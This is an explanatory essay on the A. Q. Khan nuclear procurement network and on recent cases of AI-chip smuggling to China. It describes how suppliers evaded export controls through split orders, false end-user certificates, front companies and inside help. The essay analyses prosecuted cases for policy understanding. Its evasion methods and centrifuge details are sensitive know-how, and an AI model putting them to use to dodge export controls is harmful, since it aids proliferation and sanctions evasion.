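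A gas centrifuge separates the two main kinds of uranium atom, uranium-235 and uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, and bomb designers usually want around 90 percent. The operator feeds gaseous uranium hexafluoride into a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor, which spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, and small tubes called scoops draw off gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine does very little enrichment, so a plant links thousands in cascades. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), count roughly 100 different components in each centrifuge. A specialist would recognize the rotor, but most of the other parts resemble those of ordinary pumps and industrial machinery. Separate workshops can make them,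 each working from a drawing of a single part.

### What Khan learned in the Netherlands

Khan joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972, soon after taking his doctorate in metallurgy. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. His job was to strengthen the metal parts so that the centrifuges could spin faster, according to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Within a week he had visited Urenco's plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the site but went back repeatedly with his employer's consent.

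He also read several languages, so FDO had him translate. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, reports that he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. It also reports that he could take documents home, where his wife helped him. People at the plant saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. One of them, the photographer Frits Veerman, says he warned his superiors in 1975.

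The British file is inconsistent about how high Khan's clearance went, but it is clearer that a security officer lost his job for not telling the joint commission of Urenco's three governments about him. The commission was supposed to approve any employee from a fourth country. Officials had also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for making nuclear weapons, although vetting for secrecy and vetting for proliferation had different purposes. Nobody reviewed Khan's position after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974.

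He probably became a spy because of that test. His thesis supervisor had recommended him to FDO, and Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him there. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services, and was told to stay and learn more. The British file contains no grounds for suspecting him before 1975, but the letter makes it more likely that he started spying in late 1974. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and he left for Pakistan at the end of the year.

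Khan probably took centrifuge designs, assembly instructions and a list of about 100 firms that supplied FDO and Urenco. The list may have been as valuable as the designs, since it identified companies that already made the parts to the required standard. Pakistan began ordering from Urenco's Dutch suppliers in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. After he left, he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, sometimes through intermediaries.

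### The suppliers he recruited

Khan first built the network to supply Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Breivik and Toft write that in the mid-1980s he began ordering twice as many components as the plant needed, which puzzled Western intelligence. He was turning from a buyer into a seller. Iran became a customer in the late 1980s, and Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges, or roughly a million parts at about 100 per centrifuge.

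By then Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, was handling orders, shipping and money. He had met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Tahir told Malaysian investigators that the network was loose and had no rigid hierarchy, and Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published much of his account. Tahir had good reason to play down his own rank, but his description fits a group of friends and business partners who worked on separate parts of the order.

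Gotthard Lerch, who had headed the vacuum division of the German company Leybold Heraeus, acknowledged supplying pumps and other equipment to Pakistan in the 1980s. Tahir said Lerch was responsible for having the gas-handling system for Libya built. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner specialized in vacuum valves and had dealt with Khan since the 1970s. He brought in his sons Marco, who ran the family's companies, and Urs, who trained technicians and supervised production abroad.

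Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, had known Khan since they were students in Delft. He bought equipment in Europe for Khan's laboratory over more than two decades, and Dutch courts convicted him of illegal exports in 1985 and 2005. Western newspapers had been naming Khan as a buyer for Pakistan's enrichment program since the late 1970s, so Slebos almost certainly knew about Khan's work.

The South African members had worked on their own country's nuclear program. Gerhard Wisser ran Krisch Engineering, a consulting firm near Johannesburg, where Daniel Geiges had worked for him since 1978. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004), Tahir offered Wisser a $1 million commission at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999 for finding a company to make "certain pipe work systems". Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's enrichment program in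 the 1980s and whose company, Tradefin, had the necessary workshop. The drawings from Pakistan were poor, so Wisser lent Geiges to Meyer to improve them.

Wisser said the opportunity arose by chance at the dinner, but South African prosecutors dated his involvement earlier. According to their charge sheet, he was in Dubai for technical discussions with Lerch in July 1999 (Mail & Guardian, 2006).

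### How the orders got past the controls

An exporter can avoid a license by selling something that falls just short of the description on the control list. Marco Tinner said his early deliveries to Tahir were outside the Swiss list because they were not made of the materials it specified. The Dutch tube orders of the 1970s were similar. Two companies sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The Dutch government asked the companies to stop, but it had no specific ban to invoke, and they delivered the tubes.

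Between 1988 and 1993, the German exporter Ernst Piffl's firm sold Pakistan thousands of small aluminum pipes that needed only bending and finishing to become centrifuge scoops. According to *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*, an entry in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Piffl argued that the German export control list did not cover the pipes because they were not yet scoops, and that he had believed they were parts for writing instruments. The court rejected both claims. A note to the list extended it to components designed solely for a listed product, and the pipes cost far more than pen parts would have. Piffl also had classified centrifuge drawings.

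Licensing officials could also read export rules literally. Wagner (2025), in *3 Lessons From Switzerland’s Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*, writes that the Swiss government let the company VAT export enrichment components because only complete centrifuges were banned. Buyers who ordered exactly what they needed ran a greater risk. Pakistan's attempt to buy electrical inverters with specifications that suited only enrichment centrifuges prompted an investigation in Britain.

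Dividing the plant's production among workshops hid its purpose from the people making the parts. The network gave each workshop the parts that suited its equipment. Stationary aluminum components came from Malaysia, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and Tradefin built the piping that would carry gas into and out of the centrifuges. A single component could pass through several countries. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) traces a motor housing that a Swiss workshop cut from aluminum bought through Singapore. Another part of the network installed the motor in Turkey, and the housing ended up in Libya.

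Splitting worked less well for Tradefin's system, which filled two stories and looked like a plant. Meyer built it in an open part of his factory where visitors could see it, but those with no background in enrichment would have seen only pumps and pipes. The engineers with that background were working on the project.

Each supplier, or its government, received a false end-user statement about where the goods were going. Tahir gave Marco Tinner an end-user certificate for each of several orders before 1998. Piffl's export permit named the Directorate of Technical Equipment in Islamabad, although the court concluded that the pipes were for Khan's laboratory. Wisser was first told that the piping was for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates. A later contract, signed by a "Professor Tahir", described the goods as water treatment plants for Jordan, according to the Mail & Guardian.

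Such a statement can deceive an honest exporter, but it also helps a dishonest one, who can show it to a licensing official or, later, a court. Buyers also used front companies. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) quotes a 1999 interview in which Khan said that Pakistan's program had bought mainly through offshore companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent.

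The last method was to manufacture where controls were weak. Malaysian law did not cover the centrifuge parts made there, and the police concluded that the manufacturer had broken no law. Dubai was the transshipment point, where Tahir could receive goods from one country and repack them for another. The network also moved its machines as needed, shipping a specialized lathe from Dubai to Tradefin in late 2000 to make rotors. Meyer could not get the special steel in South Africa, so the lathe went back a year later, and investigators eventually found it in Libya.

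Moving production abroad also meant moving knowledge, which is harder to stop at a border than goods. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment on the Tinners, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), lists much work of this kind alongside the goods they delivered, including redrawing centrifuge blueprints, translating manuals, and training technicians in Dubai and Turkey. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) describes the trade in drawings and training as almost invisible to the authorities until Libya gave up its program. A licensing office in Bern would have had much less chance of stopping a Swiss consultant who flew to Malaysia and supervised the manufacture of centrifuge casings than of stopping a shipment of finished ones.

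### From Singapore aluminum to Libyan centrifuges

The best-documented example begins in 2001, when Tahir offered a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a contract for what he said were oil and gas components. SCOPE had about 30 permanent employees at a factory in Shah Alam, outside Kuala Lumpur. Its parent company served the oil industry, so the order looked like normal business.

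SCOPE bought its metal from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German supplier. Documents that the Institute for Science and International Security obtained show that Urs Tinner was involved from the beginning. A November 2001 delivery note lists him as the contact for SCOPE's predecessor company, five months before he became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant. SCOPE faxed Bikar 15 drawings at his request, showing that many of the tubes were poor quality. In early March 2002, Bikar asked one of its own brokers for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes were poor. Someone at SCOPE had evidently compared the metal closely with the specifications.

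Another delivery note lists an aluminum tube 2.3 meters long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimeters and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE cut two outer casings for the P2 centrifuge from each such tube. The P2 was Pakistan's version of a German design, and Khan had translated documents about that type of machine at Almelo.

Malaysian police counted 300 metric tons of aluminum in two common grades, 6061 and 6082, and stressed that neither was a controlled item. That was true of those grades, but the police left out the tubes in a stronger alloy, 7075, that appear on a June 2002 invoice from Bikar to Tinner at SCOPE. These tubes were for the rotors of the older P1 centrifuge, and another Malaysian company near SCOPE made them into rotors. They were on international dual-use lists and usually needed a license. A check on this invoice could have prompted someone to ask what the tubes were for,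 even if nobody at SCOPE understood the purpose of the casings.

At the factory, Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying that he was protecting trade secrets. According to the police report, this explanation aroused no suspicion, and it would have been reasonable in a business with valuable designs. Many employees said he also erased the technical drawings from the company's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. Without the drawings, SCOPE could not later show an outside expert what it had been making.

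SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all addressed to Aryash Trading Company. A delivery note from August 2002 was addressed to another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. Tinner, who was advising SCOPE, had it send that consignment to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory instead. According to his brother Marco, Tinner had set up a Dubai company of that name for Tahir.

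Tahir sent five containers from Dubai on the ship BBC China, which the authorities stopped on its way to Libya in October 2003. The police list of the contents adds up to about 25,400 parts of nine types. Three of the types, including the casings, came in exactly 2,208 copies, which suggests sets for 2,208 identical machines. Cutting that many casings would have taken 1,104 of the large tubes, or roughly 90 tons of aluminum. But SCOPE's customer was in Dubai, and SCOPE's records contain no shipment to Libya.

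The value of the order is uncertain. The Inspector General of Police put it at about 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the exchange rate of the time, while Breivik and Toft give $13 million for 25,000 components.

SCOPE's managers said they had acted in good faith. According to the Taipei Times (2004), a spokeswoman for the parent company said that its engineers could not tell what the parts were for. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board partly supported this. Its experts looked at photographs of the seized parts and said they could not identify a definite use without seeing much more of the assembly.

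The police accepted SCOPE's account, and Albright and Hinderstein, drawing on the police investigation, thought the owners seemed unaware. American officials reportedly had doubts. SCOPE's parent company belonged to a son of the prime minister, who had ordered the police inquiry. The technical evidence makes the staff's ignorance believable, but someone should have asked why a consultant was erasing the drawings of supposedly ordinary oil parts.

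### What the suppliers said they knew

The other participants were specialists, so they could less plausibly claim ignorance. The table compares what they said with the evidence against them, using the Swiss judgment, the Los Angeles Times report and later accounts of the South African case.

| Participant | What he said he knew | Evidence that he knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Tinner | He assumed that the work was for Pakistan and became suspicious around 2002 | Minutes of an October 1998 meeting with Khan, about making parts for 2,000 "machines" a year; a plan he digitized in 2000 for enriching uranium to 90 percent |
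| Marco Tinner | He could assume from 1999 or 2000 that the goods were for nuclear technology; he later said he had suspected centrifuges only in mid-2002 | Tahir had him use code names from 1997 |
| Urs Tinner | He recognized the centrifuges only while training technicians, and Tahir told him about Libya shortly before the BBC China was stopped | A trainee had already let slip that he lived in Libya |
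| Johan Meyer | He knew that the system was for enriching uranium, but not where | He told Wisser in 2003 that a payment had come from Libya |
| Gerhard Wisser | He thought the piping was for water purification | His nuclear experience; his guilty plea in 2007 |
| Daniel Geiges | He thought the piping was for water purification | His guilty plea in 2007; his later estimate of the plant's output |

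Much of the Tinners' defense concerned which country would receive the equipment rather than what it was for. Friedrich admitted that Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 had shown him that Khan's assurances of peaceful use were false. The family kept working for Khan for another five years, until it was working for the CIA. The 2000 plan linked 5,832 centrifuges to enrich uranium to 90 percent, whereas Urenco's plants enriched it to only about 5 percent for reactor fuel.

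The Bundesstrafgericht found the Tinners' intent beyond question, mainly because they knew about the 1998 tests, but it was more cautious about Libya. The indictment they accepted charged them with at least tolerating the risk that they were helping an unknown recipient's weapons program. Tahir claimed that every contractor knew the goods were for Libya, but the court noted that he had not been formally sworn in as a witness and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. The Tinners also had a strong financial reason not to ask who the goods were for. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* (2012), report evidence that they received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir.

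Wisser's account describes something close to the conscious disregard that American export law treats as knowledge. He later said that when Tahir told him about the refinery, he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that." Tahir refused to meet Meyer and had Wisser relay payment requests by telephone. In 2003 two Arab visitors spent a week testing the finished system, and Wisser said that they ignored Meyer's written question about who would receive it. He and Meyer packed it for shipment anyway. According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *AQ Khan Trial*, Wisser acknowledged in his guilty plea that he had worked with Khan, Tahir and Lerch on enrichment plants for both Libya and Pakistan.

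Geiges was franker with the journalist Steve Coll. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he realized after two years that the customers must be Middle Eastern. He justified continuing by arguing that the plant would yield only enough uranium for one bomb a year, so catching up with Israel would have taken about two centuries. His argument shows that he was no longer thinking of the plant as a source of clean water.

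Accounts differ on whether Lerch knew he was helping a nuclear weapons program. The judge at his German trial said he had supplied equipment despite knowing that Libya was trying to build nuclear weapons, according to the Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes*. The Arms Control Association reported that the German government had been unable to substantiate that he was knowingly involved. He was convicted in a shortened procedure, so the evidence was never tested in a full trial. Still, he had sold vacuum equipment to Pakistan's program in the 1980s, and few people were better placed to recognize a gas-handling system for centrifuges.

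Many firms outside this circle supplied metal, furnaces or machine tools. The police thought that some suppliers knew what the parts were for and that others did not, because the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. Not knowing is plausible for a metal dealer with one order, but much less so for an engineer who saw how several orders fitted together.

### Khan as exporter and official

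Khan's suppliers had to get past their governments' controls, but he faced hardly any in Pakistan. He had run the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta since the 1970s, and in 1981 the government renamed it Khan Research Laboratories after him. The state gave him money, secrecy and freedom from ordinary accounting so that he could buy centrifuge parts that other countries refused to sell. Breivik and Toft report that he had cargo planes at his disposal and that customs officers did not inspect the laboratory's imports or exports. A thesis by Christopher Clary, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, traces the export business to this state purchasing operation.

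The arrangement removed nearly every step in the licensing sequence. Khan's laboratory owned the goods and decided what they were. Its work was too secret for outsiders to ask about, and nobody opened the crates. Even Benazir Bhutto could not visit the laboratory at Kahuta when she was prime minister. The army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told her that briefings there were on a "need to know basis".

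Pakistan issued export rules for nuclear goods between 1998 and 2000. Lin explains in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that exporters of nuclear equipment had to get a certificate from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's institutional rival. But the 2000 rules automatically exempted agencies under the defense ministry, and a trade official could waive them for any enterprise. Lin doubts that Khan used these exemptions, because he faced so little oversight that he didn't need a legal way around the rules.

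This freedom allowed Khan to send nuclear equipment and material to Iran and Libya, according to Tahir's statements. In 1994 or 1995, Tahir said, Khan asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir arranged the transshipment in Dubai, and the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Khan also told him that uranium hexafluoride had been flown to Libya around 2001 and that complete centrifuges had followed in 2001 or 2002.

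General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler, removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001. If Tahir remembered those last dates correctly, at least some of the flights left after that, and somebody still in office probably helped to load them. That person could have been one of Khan's former subordinates acting without orders. Pakistani investigators questioned between 11 and 25 of the laboratory's employees about the scandal but prosecuted none of them.

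### What senior officers knew

In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said nobody in the government had authorized his exports. Musharraf pardoned him within a day. Khan later said he had only followed orders. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly, so neither version has been properly tested.

Investigators found that large quantities of hardware had moved in and out of Pakistan, from a program that the army guarded. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that Khan acted alone. Musharraf argued that Khan had mostly passed on knowledge, which nobody could have detected. Khan also owned several luxury properties that he could not have afforded on his salary. Scientists at his laboratory reportedly warned the authorities about suspicious activities in 1998, and Musharraf admitted in 2005 that he had long had suspicions.

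The laboratory even advertised at an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, where it offered a brochure of nuclear-related products. Its staff told a reporter from Jane's that the government had approved everything in the brochure for export. Pakistani intelligence called the brochure a fake, although the government had announced that it could export nuclear equipment.

Two American officials said that Beg, the army chief, had discussed nuclear cooperation with Iran around 1990. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon recalled Beg threatening to share the technology if American support fell short. Robert Oakley, the US ambassador, recalled an understanding with Tehran that would bring Pakistan oil and conventional weapons. Beg denied Rowen's account but later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were too outdated to help Iran soon. If that is true,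 Beg knew of an export and did nothing about it, but his admission doesn't establish that he ordered the export or was paid for it.

Breivik and Toft consider it implausible that Khan acted without at least tacit acceptance from powerful people in the army or the government. Albright and Rietz partly disagree, arguing that Khan acted outside the government's authority in Libya and Iran and went beyond what it had approved in North Korea.

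The two views are easier to reconcile customer by customer. Most of Libya's parts came from workshops in other countries and never passed through Pakistan, so Khan needed little official help beyond the flights. The used centrifuges for Iran, however, had to leave a guarded program by land or sea. Pakistan's own missile dealings with North Korea gave Khan's laboratory an official reason for contact with that country.

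The most specific allegation of payment also concerns North Korea. In July 2011 the Washington Post published a letter to Khan, dated July 15, 1998, that appeared to come from a senior North Korean official. According to the letter, Pakistan's army chief had received $3 million, and another general had received $500,000 and some jewelry. The writer asked Khan to hand over the agreed documents and components. Both officers denied taking any money, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery. Some Western intelligence officials thought it was genuine because it fitted what they already knew of the dealings.

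The letter's history makes it hard to rely on. Khan supplied the copy, through the British journalist Simon Henderson, while he was trying to show that the army shared responsibility for his exports. Even if the letter is genuine, it proves only what the North Koreans believed had happened to their money. Khan said he delivered the cash in person, so he could have kept some or all of it. Nobody has published a bank record or an admission by either general that would settle the matter.

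## False buyers of AI chips, and how far they need help from inside

People who want AI accelerators for China lie about who is buying them and where they will go. They can't disguise the product itself, as Khan's suppliers could by passing off centrifuge casings as oil equipment, because Nvidia knows what an H200 is. In four American prosecutions of this kind, no employee of Nvidia or of a server manufacturer faces charges. In a fifth case, in Taiwan, prosecutors have indicted a manager from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

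### Hao Global and the chips from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought chips through Hao Global, a shell company he owned in Houston. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. He and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

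The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructs the purchases from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's American compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier took the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

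For his second order, Hsu said that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 2,400 chips and cost $55.6 million. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three, and BIS agents detained the first part in Atlanta in February. Lenovo knew that the stated end user was now in Thailand instead of America, which is not unusual for a reseller, but it could not see that the money for the deposit came from Hong Kong.

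After Atlanta, prosecutors say, the smugglers began disguising the chips. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer with a small technology company in New York, allegedly directed workers at warehouses in the area through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. The workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the name of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export papers listed the goods as "adapters", and the shipments went to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators found five such shipments. The new labels could only have been meant to deceive carriers and customs officers, because Lenovo had already released the chips by then.

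Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether it should have checked more carefully. That is a fair question, because the buyer was a shell company that agreed to buy some 7,000 chips, but a failure to check carefully would not make Lenovo complicit.

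The Justice Department alleges that employees of one freight company, a Hong Kong firm working for the buyers, conspired with Gong and, separately, with Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The court documents do not name the courier that collected Hsu's first order.

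### Resellers who write their own export papers

A smuggler who buys chips inside the United States looks like a domestic customer to the manufacturer. He then exports the chips and fills in the export declaration himself, so he needs no accomplice at the manufacturer to falsify it.

The largest American case of this type concerns Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced his arrest on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that they allegedly submitted documents naming permissible end users and destinations.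 Sales to independent companies in those two countries generally needed no license at the time, so a false name on the form could make a license seem unnecessary.

According to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments were odder than the paperwork, because shipping companies normally charge for moving servers and do not pay for them. EarthMade's bank could have noticed this, but a manufacturer that dealt only with EarthMade would have had no reason to see the transfers. The announced charges are against Lui alone and do not accuse anyone at a manufacturer.

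In Tampa, Florida, four people allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a front company that never did any real estate business. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes four planned exports through countries that included Malaysia and Thailand. The first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, contained about 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly wrote fake contracts, misled the authorities about where the chips were going and received more than $3.8 million from China.

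A realtor that exports supercomputers should attract attention, but only from someone who sees both the company's name and the goods. Prosecutors also allege that one of the four supplied the chips through his own electronics company in Alabama. If so, he was a complicit seller, though nobody at Nvidia or Hewlett Packard Enterprise faces charges.

### The Thai order that staff stopped

Staff at the selling companies blocked one large order. In late 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a distributor in Georgia, tried to buy 232 servers from a California manufacturer for $61,788,560, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The indictment names neither the manufacturer nor the chip supplier, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies them as probably Super Micro and Nvidia. Prosecutors allege that the servers were for China and that English was working with Matthew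 Kelly, who had a consulting company in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, whose Hong Kong company supposedly sold fitness electronics.

On January 26, 2024, the manufacturer replied to an email from English, objecting that the Thai company that was supposed to be buying the servers was not included in the correspondence, and that Zheng's company, which was included, was based in China. Employees of the chip supplier, who also had to vet the order, were suspicious too. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded what English had already paid. It took no technical skill or secret intelligence to notice that the customer was missing from the list of recipients.

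In April, English allegedly tried again, asking the manufacturer to export 500 H100s to a different Thai company and supplying an end-user certificate in that company's name. The certificate addressed the objection about the missing customer but didn't prove that the customer was real. Nvidia says that the would-be smugglers never received chips from it and that the case proves its due diligence works well. It worked on this order, but the buyers had made a beginner's mistake.

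Messages on Kelly's phone, from a group chat called "GPU Partnership", suggest the three understood the problem. Zheng told the others not to mention China and to remove a passage about customers there. English asked for a written statement that nothing illegal was going on. He wrote that the servers were "like gold" and that he could not risk his partnership with the manufacturer. His lawyers could present this request as caution, although a statement from Zheng would not have verified anything.

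### Help from Nvidia and Super Micro staff in Taiwan

If CRN has identified the companies correctly, the same two approved an order in September 2025 from a buyer with a much weaker story, Flying Tiger Technology. This Taiwanese server dealer wanted machines with B300s, a more powerful chip than the B200. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung allege that it planned from the start to resell the machines in China, according to *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026), an article on the news site ETtoday.

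In February 2025 Flying Tiger's managers took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point. Flying Tiger then got onto the list of approved buyers. In July, after a Chinese customer appeared, it began recruiting people at the companies that would handle or check the order. A senior Super Micro sales manager named Lin allegedly explained how his employer reviewed such sales, so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right documents in advance. He also helped it approach Chang, a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, for an allocation of B300s.

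Super Micro also checks where a buyer's funds come from, which could have exposed the scheme. Lu, the general manager of the distributor Albatron, allegedly got around this by placing the order through Albatron and advancing the payment, so that Super Micro was dealing with an established distributor. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* relays a description of the whole compliance system as "defeated from the inside".

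The last obstacle was a site visit, which the two companies required for orders of eight or more servers, and Flying Tiger had ordered 130. Tsai, a project manager at the data center operator Chief Telecom, allegedly helped make it look as if the servers would run in his company's machine room. On September 8 Flying Tiger's general manager filled in an end-user statement naming Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the location.

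Two days later Chang, Lin and Lu toured the site with the buyer and with other Nvidia and Super Micro employees who didn't know about the plan. Flying Tiger produced a price quotation instead of a lease. The room lacked the space, power and network capacity for the order. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 such servers would need nearly two megawatts before any cooling. A question about the electricity supply should have ended the sale, but the people best placed to ask it allegedly already knew that the supply was inadequate.

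Chang then emailed Nvidia's senior management to say the checks were complete and ask for approval, according to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency. Prosecutors say he also hid that Flying Tiger lacked the money and that a Chinese company was paying. His managers had a completed site check and a colleague's assurance, so to discover the truth they would have had to repeat the visit with different people.

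Super Micro agreed to deliver the servers in three batches. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors put the illegal profit at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 for each server that reached China. That is slightly more than the $266,000 English had offered as the full price of each of his older machines.

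During the second batch, another Super Micro manager, Wang, allegedly hinted to Lin that he knew where the servers were going. Instead of reporting it, Wang allegedly accepted a share of the profits from Lin.

The case became public in May 2026, when prosecutors asked to detain three people. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called it Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On August 24, prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery. According to the Liberty Times, some reports give the number as nine because another defendant faces charges in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor. Lu has confessed, but prosecutors say Chang evades the important details. The man who actually controlled Flying Tiger is still wanted, according to Focus Taiwan.

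A charge of breach of trust treats the employee's company as a victim. That fits Super Micro, which says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. It also fits Albatron, from which Lu and Lin allegedly helped take about NT$39 million. A company can therefore be deceived about a sale even when someone on its sales staff is complicit.

### What an insider adds

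The table compares the cases at their latest reported stage. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the charges in Tampa and Keelung as allegations.

| Case | Goods | Accused of knowing on the selling side | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | About 7,000 H100s and H200s, some of which BIS seized | Nobody at Lenovo | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
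| Janford Realtor | About 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | One defendant, who allegedly supplied chips | Four people indicted in 2025 |
| Thailand | 232 servers, then 500 H100s; Nvidia says it supplied none | English, the distributor | Three people in custody in March 2026 |
| California | Servers worth more than $300 million | Lui, the reseller | Indicted on September 29, 2026 |
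| Keelung | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Managers at Nvidia, Super Micro and Albatron | Eight people indicted on August 24, 2026, and one in a related case |

The third column lists accusations, so it probably understates how many people knew. Prosecutors need evidence of what someone was thinking, and a salesperson who suspected the truth and kept quiet may leave none. Still, because Hsu pleaded guilty, the Hao Global case is fairly solid evidence that a false buyer can get hundreds of advanced chips out of the United States without the manufacturer's help.

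The clearest advantage of having an insider is knowing the checks in advance. English and Zheng lost their order because they left the supposed customer out of an email. Someone in Lin's position could easily have warned them. Flying Tiger knew which documents Super Micro would ask for and had weeks to produce them.

An insider can also get scarce chips allocated to a buyer who would not otherwise receive them. Hsu's money and plausible story were enough to get H100s and H200s, but Nvidia controlled B300s more tightly. For those, a buyer needed a place on the approved list and then an allocation. Chang's alleged help with the allocation was arguably more useful than any forged document, because a forged document could not supply the chips.

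An insider can also answer awkward questions more credibly than an outsider. Hsu had to persuade Lenovo's compliance team himself, and a stranger's assurance invites some doubt. When Chang reported that the site check was complete, his managers were hearing it from the person whose job was to be suspicious on their behalf. The other employees on the visit may have been less wary for the same reason.

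The evidence that insiders increase the volume smuggled is more mixed. To stay below the threshold for a site visit, Flying Tiger would have had to split its 130 servers into 19 orders of seven or fewer, which would soon have looked strange. With inside help, it could place one order. The separate American case over Super Micro servers, in which a company co-founder has pleaded not guilty, involves $2.5 billion worth of equipment, far more than the case of any false buyer in the table. But Lui allegedly moved over $300 million worth of servers without an accomplice at the manufacturer, while the Keelung group, with managers at several companies, got only 74 servers to China.

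The difference is probably how closely the seller checked the buyer. Lui allegedly bought in 2023 and 2024 as an American reseller, while Flying Tiger had to pass a funding review and a site visit in 2025. A false buyer has little need for an insider when a plausible story satisfies the seller. Stricter customer checks stop more false buyers, but they also make a corrupt manager more useful to the ones still trying.

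Insiders also have drawbacks for a smuggler. Lin had to buy Wang's silence, and Lu has confessed and cooperated. But schemes run by outsiders can be just as hard to keep secret. Gong's alleged group chat, for example, had at least 20 members.

### How many chips reach China

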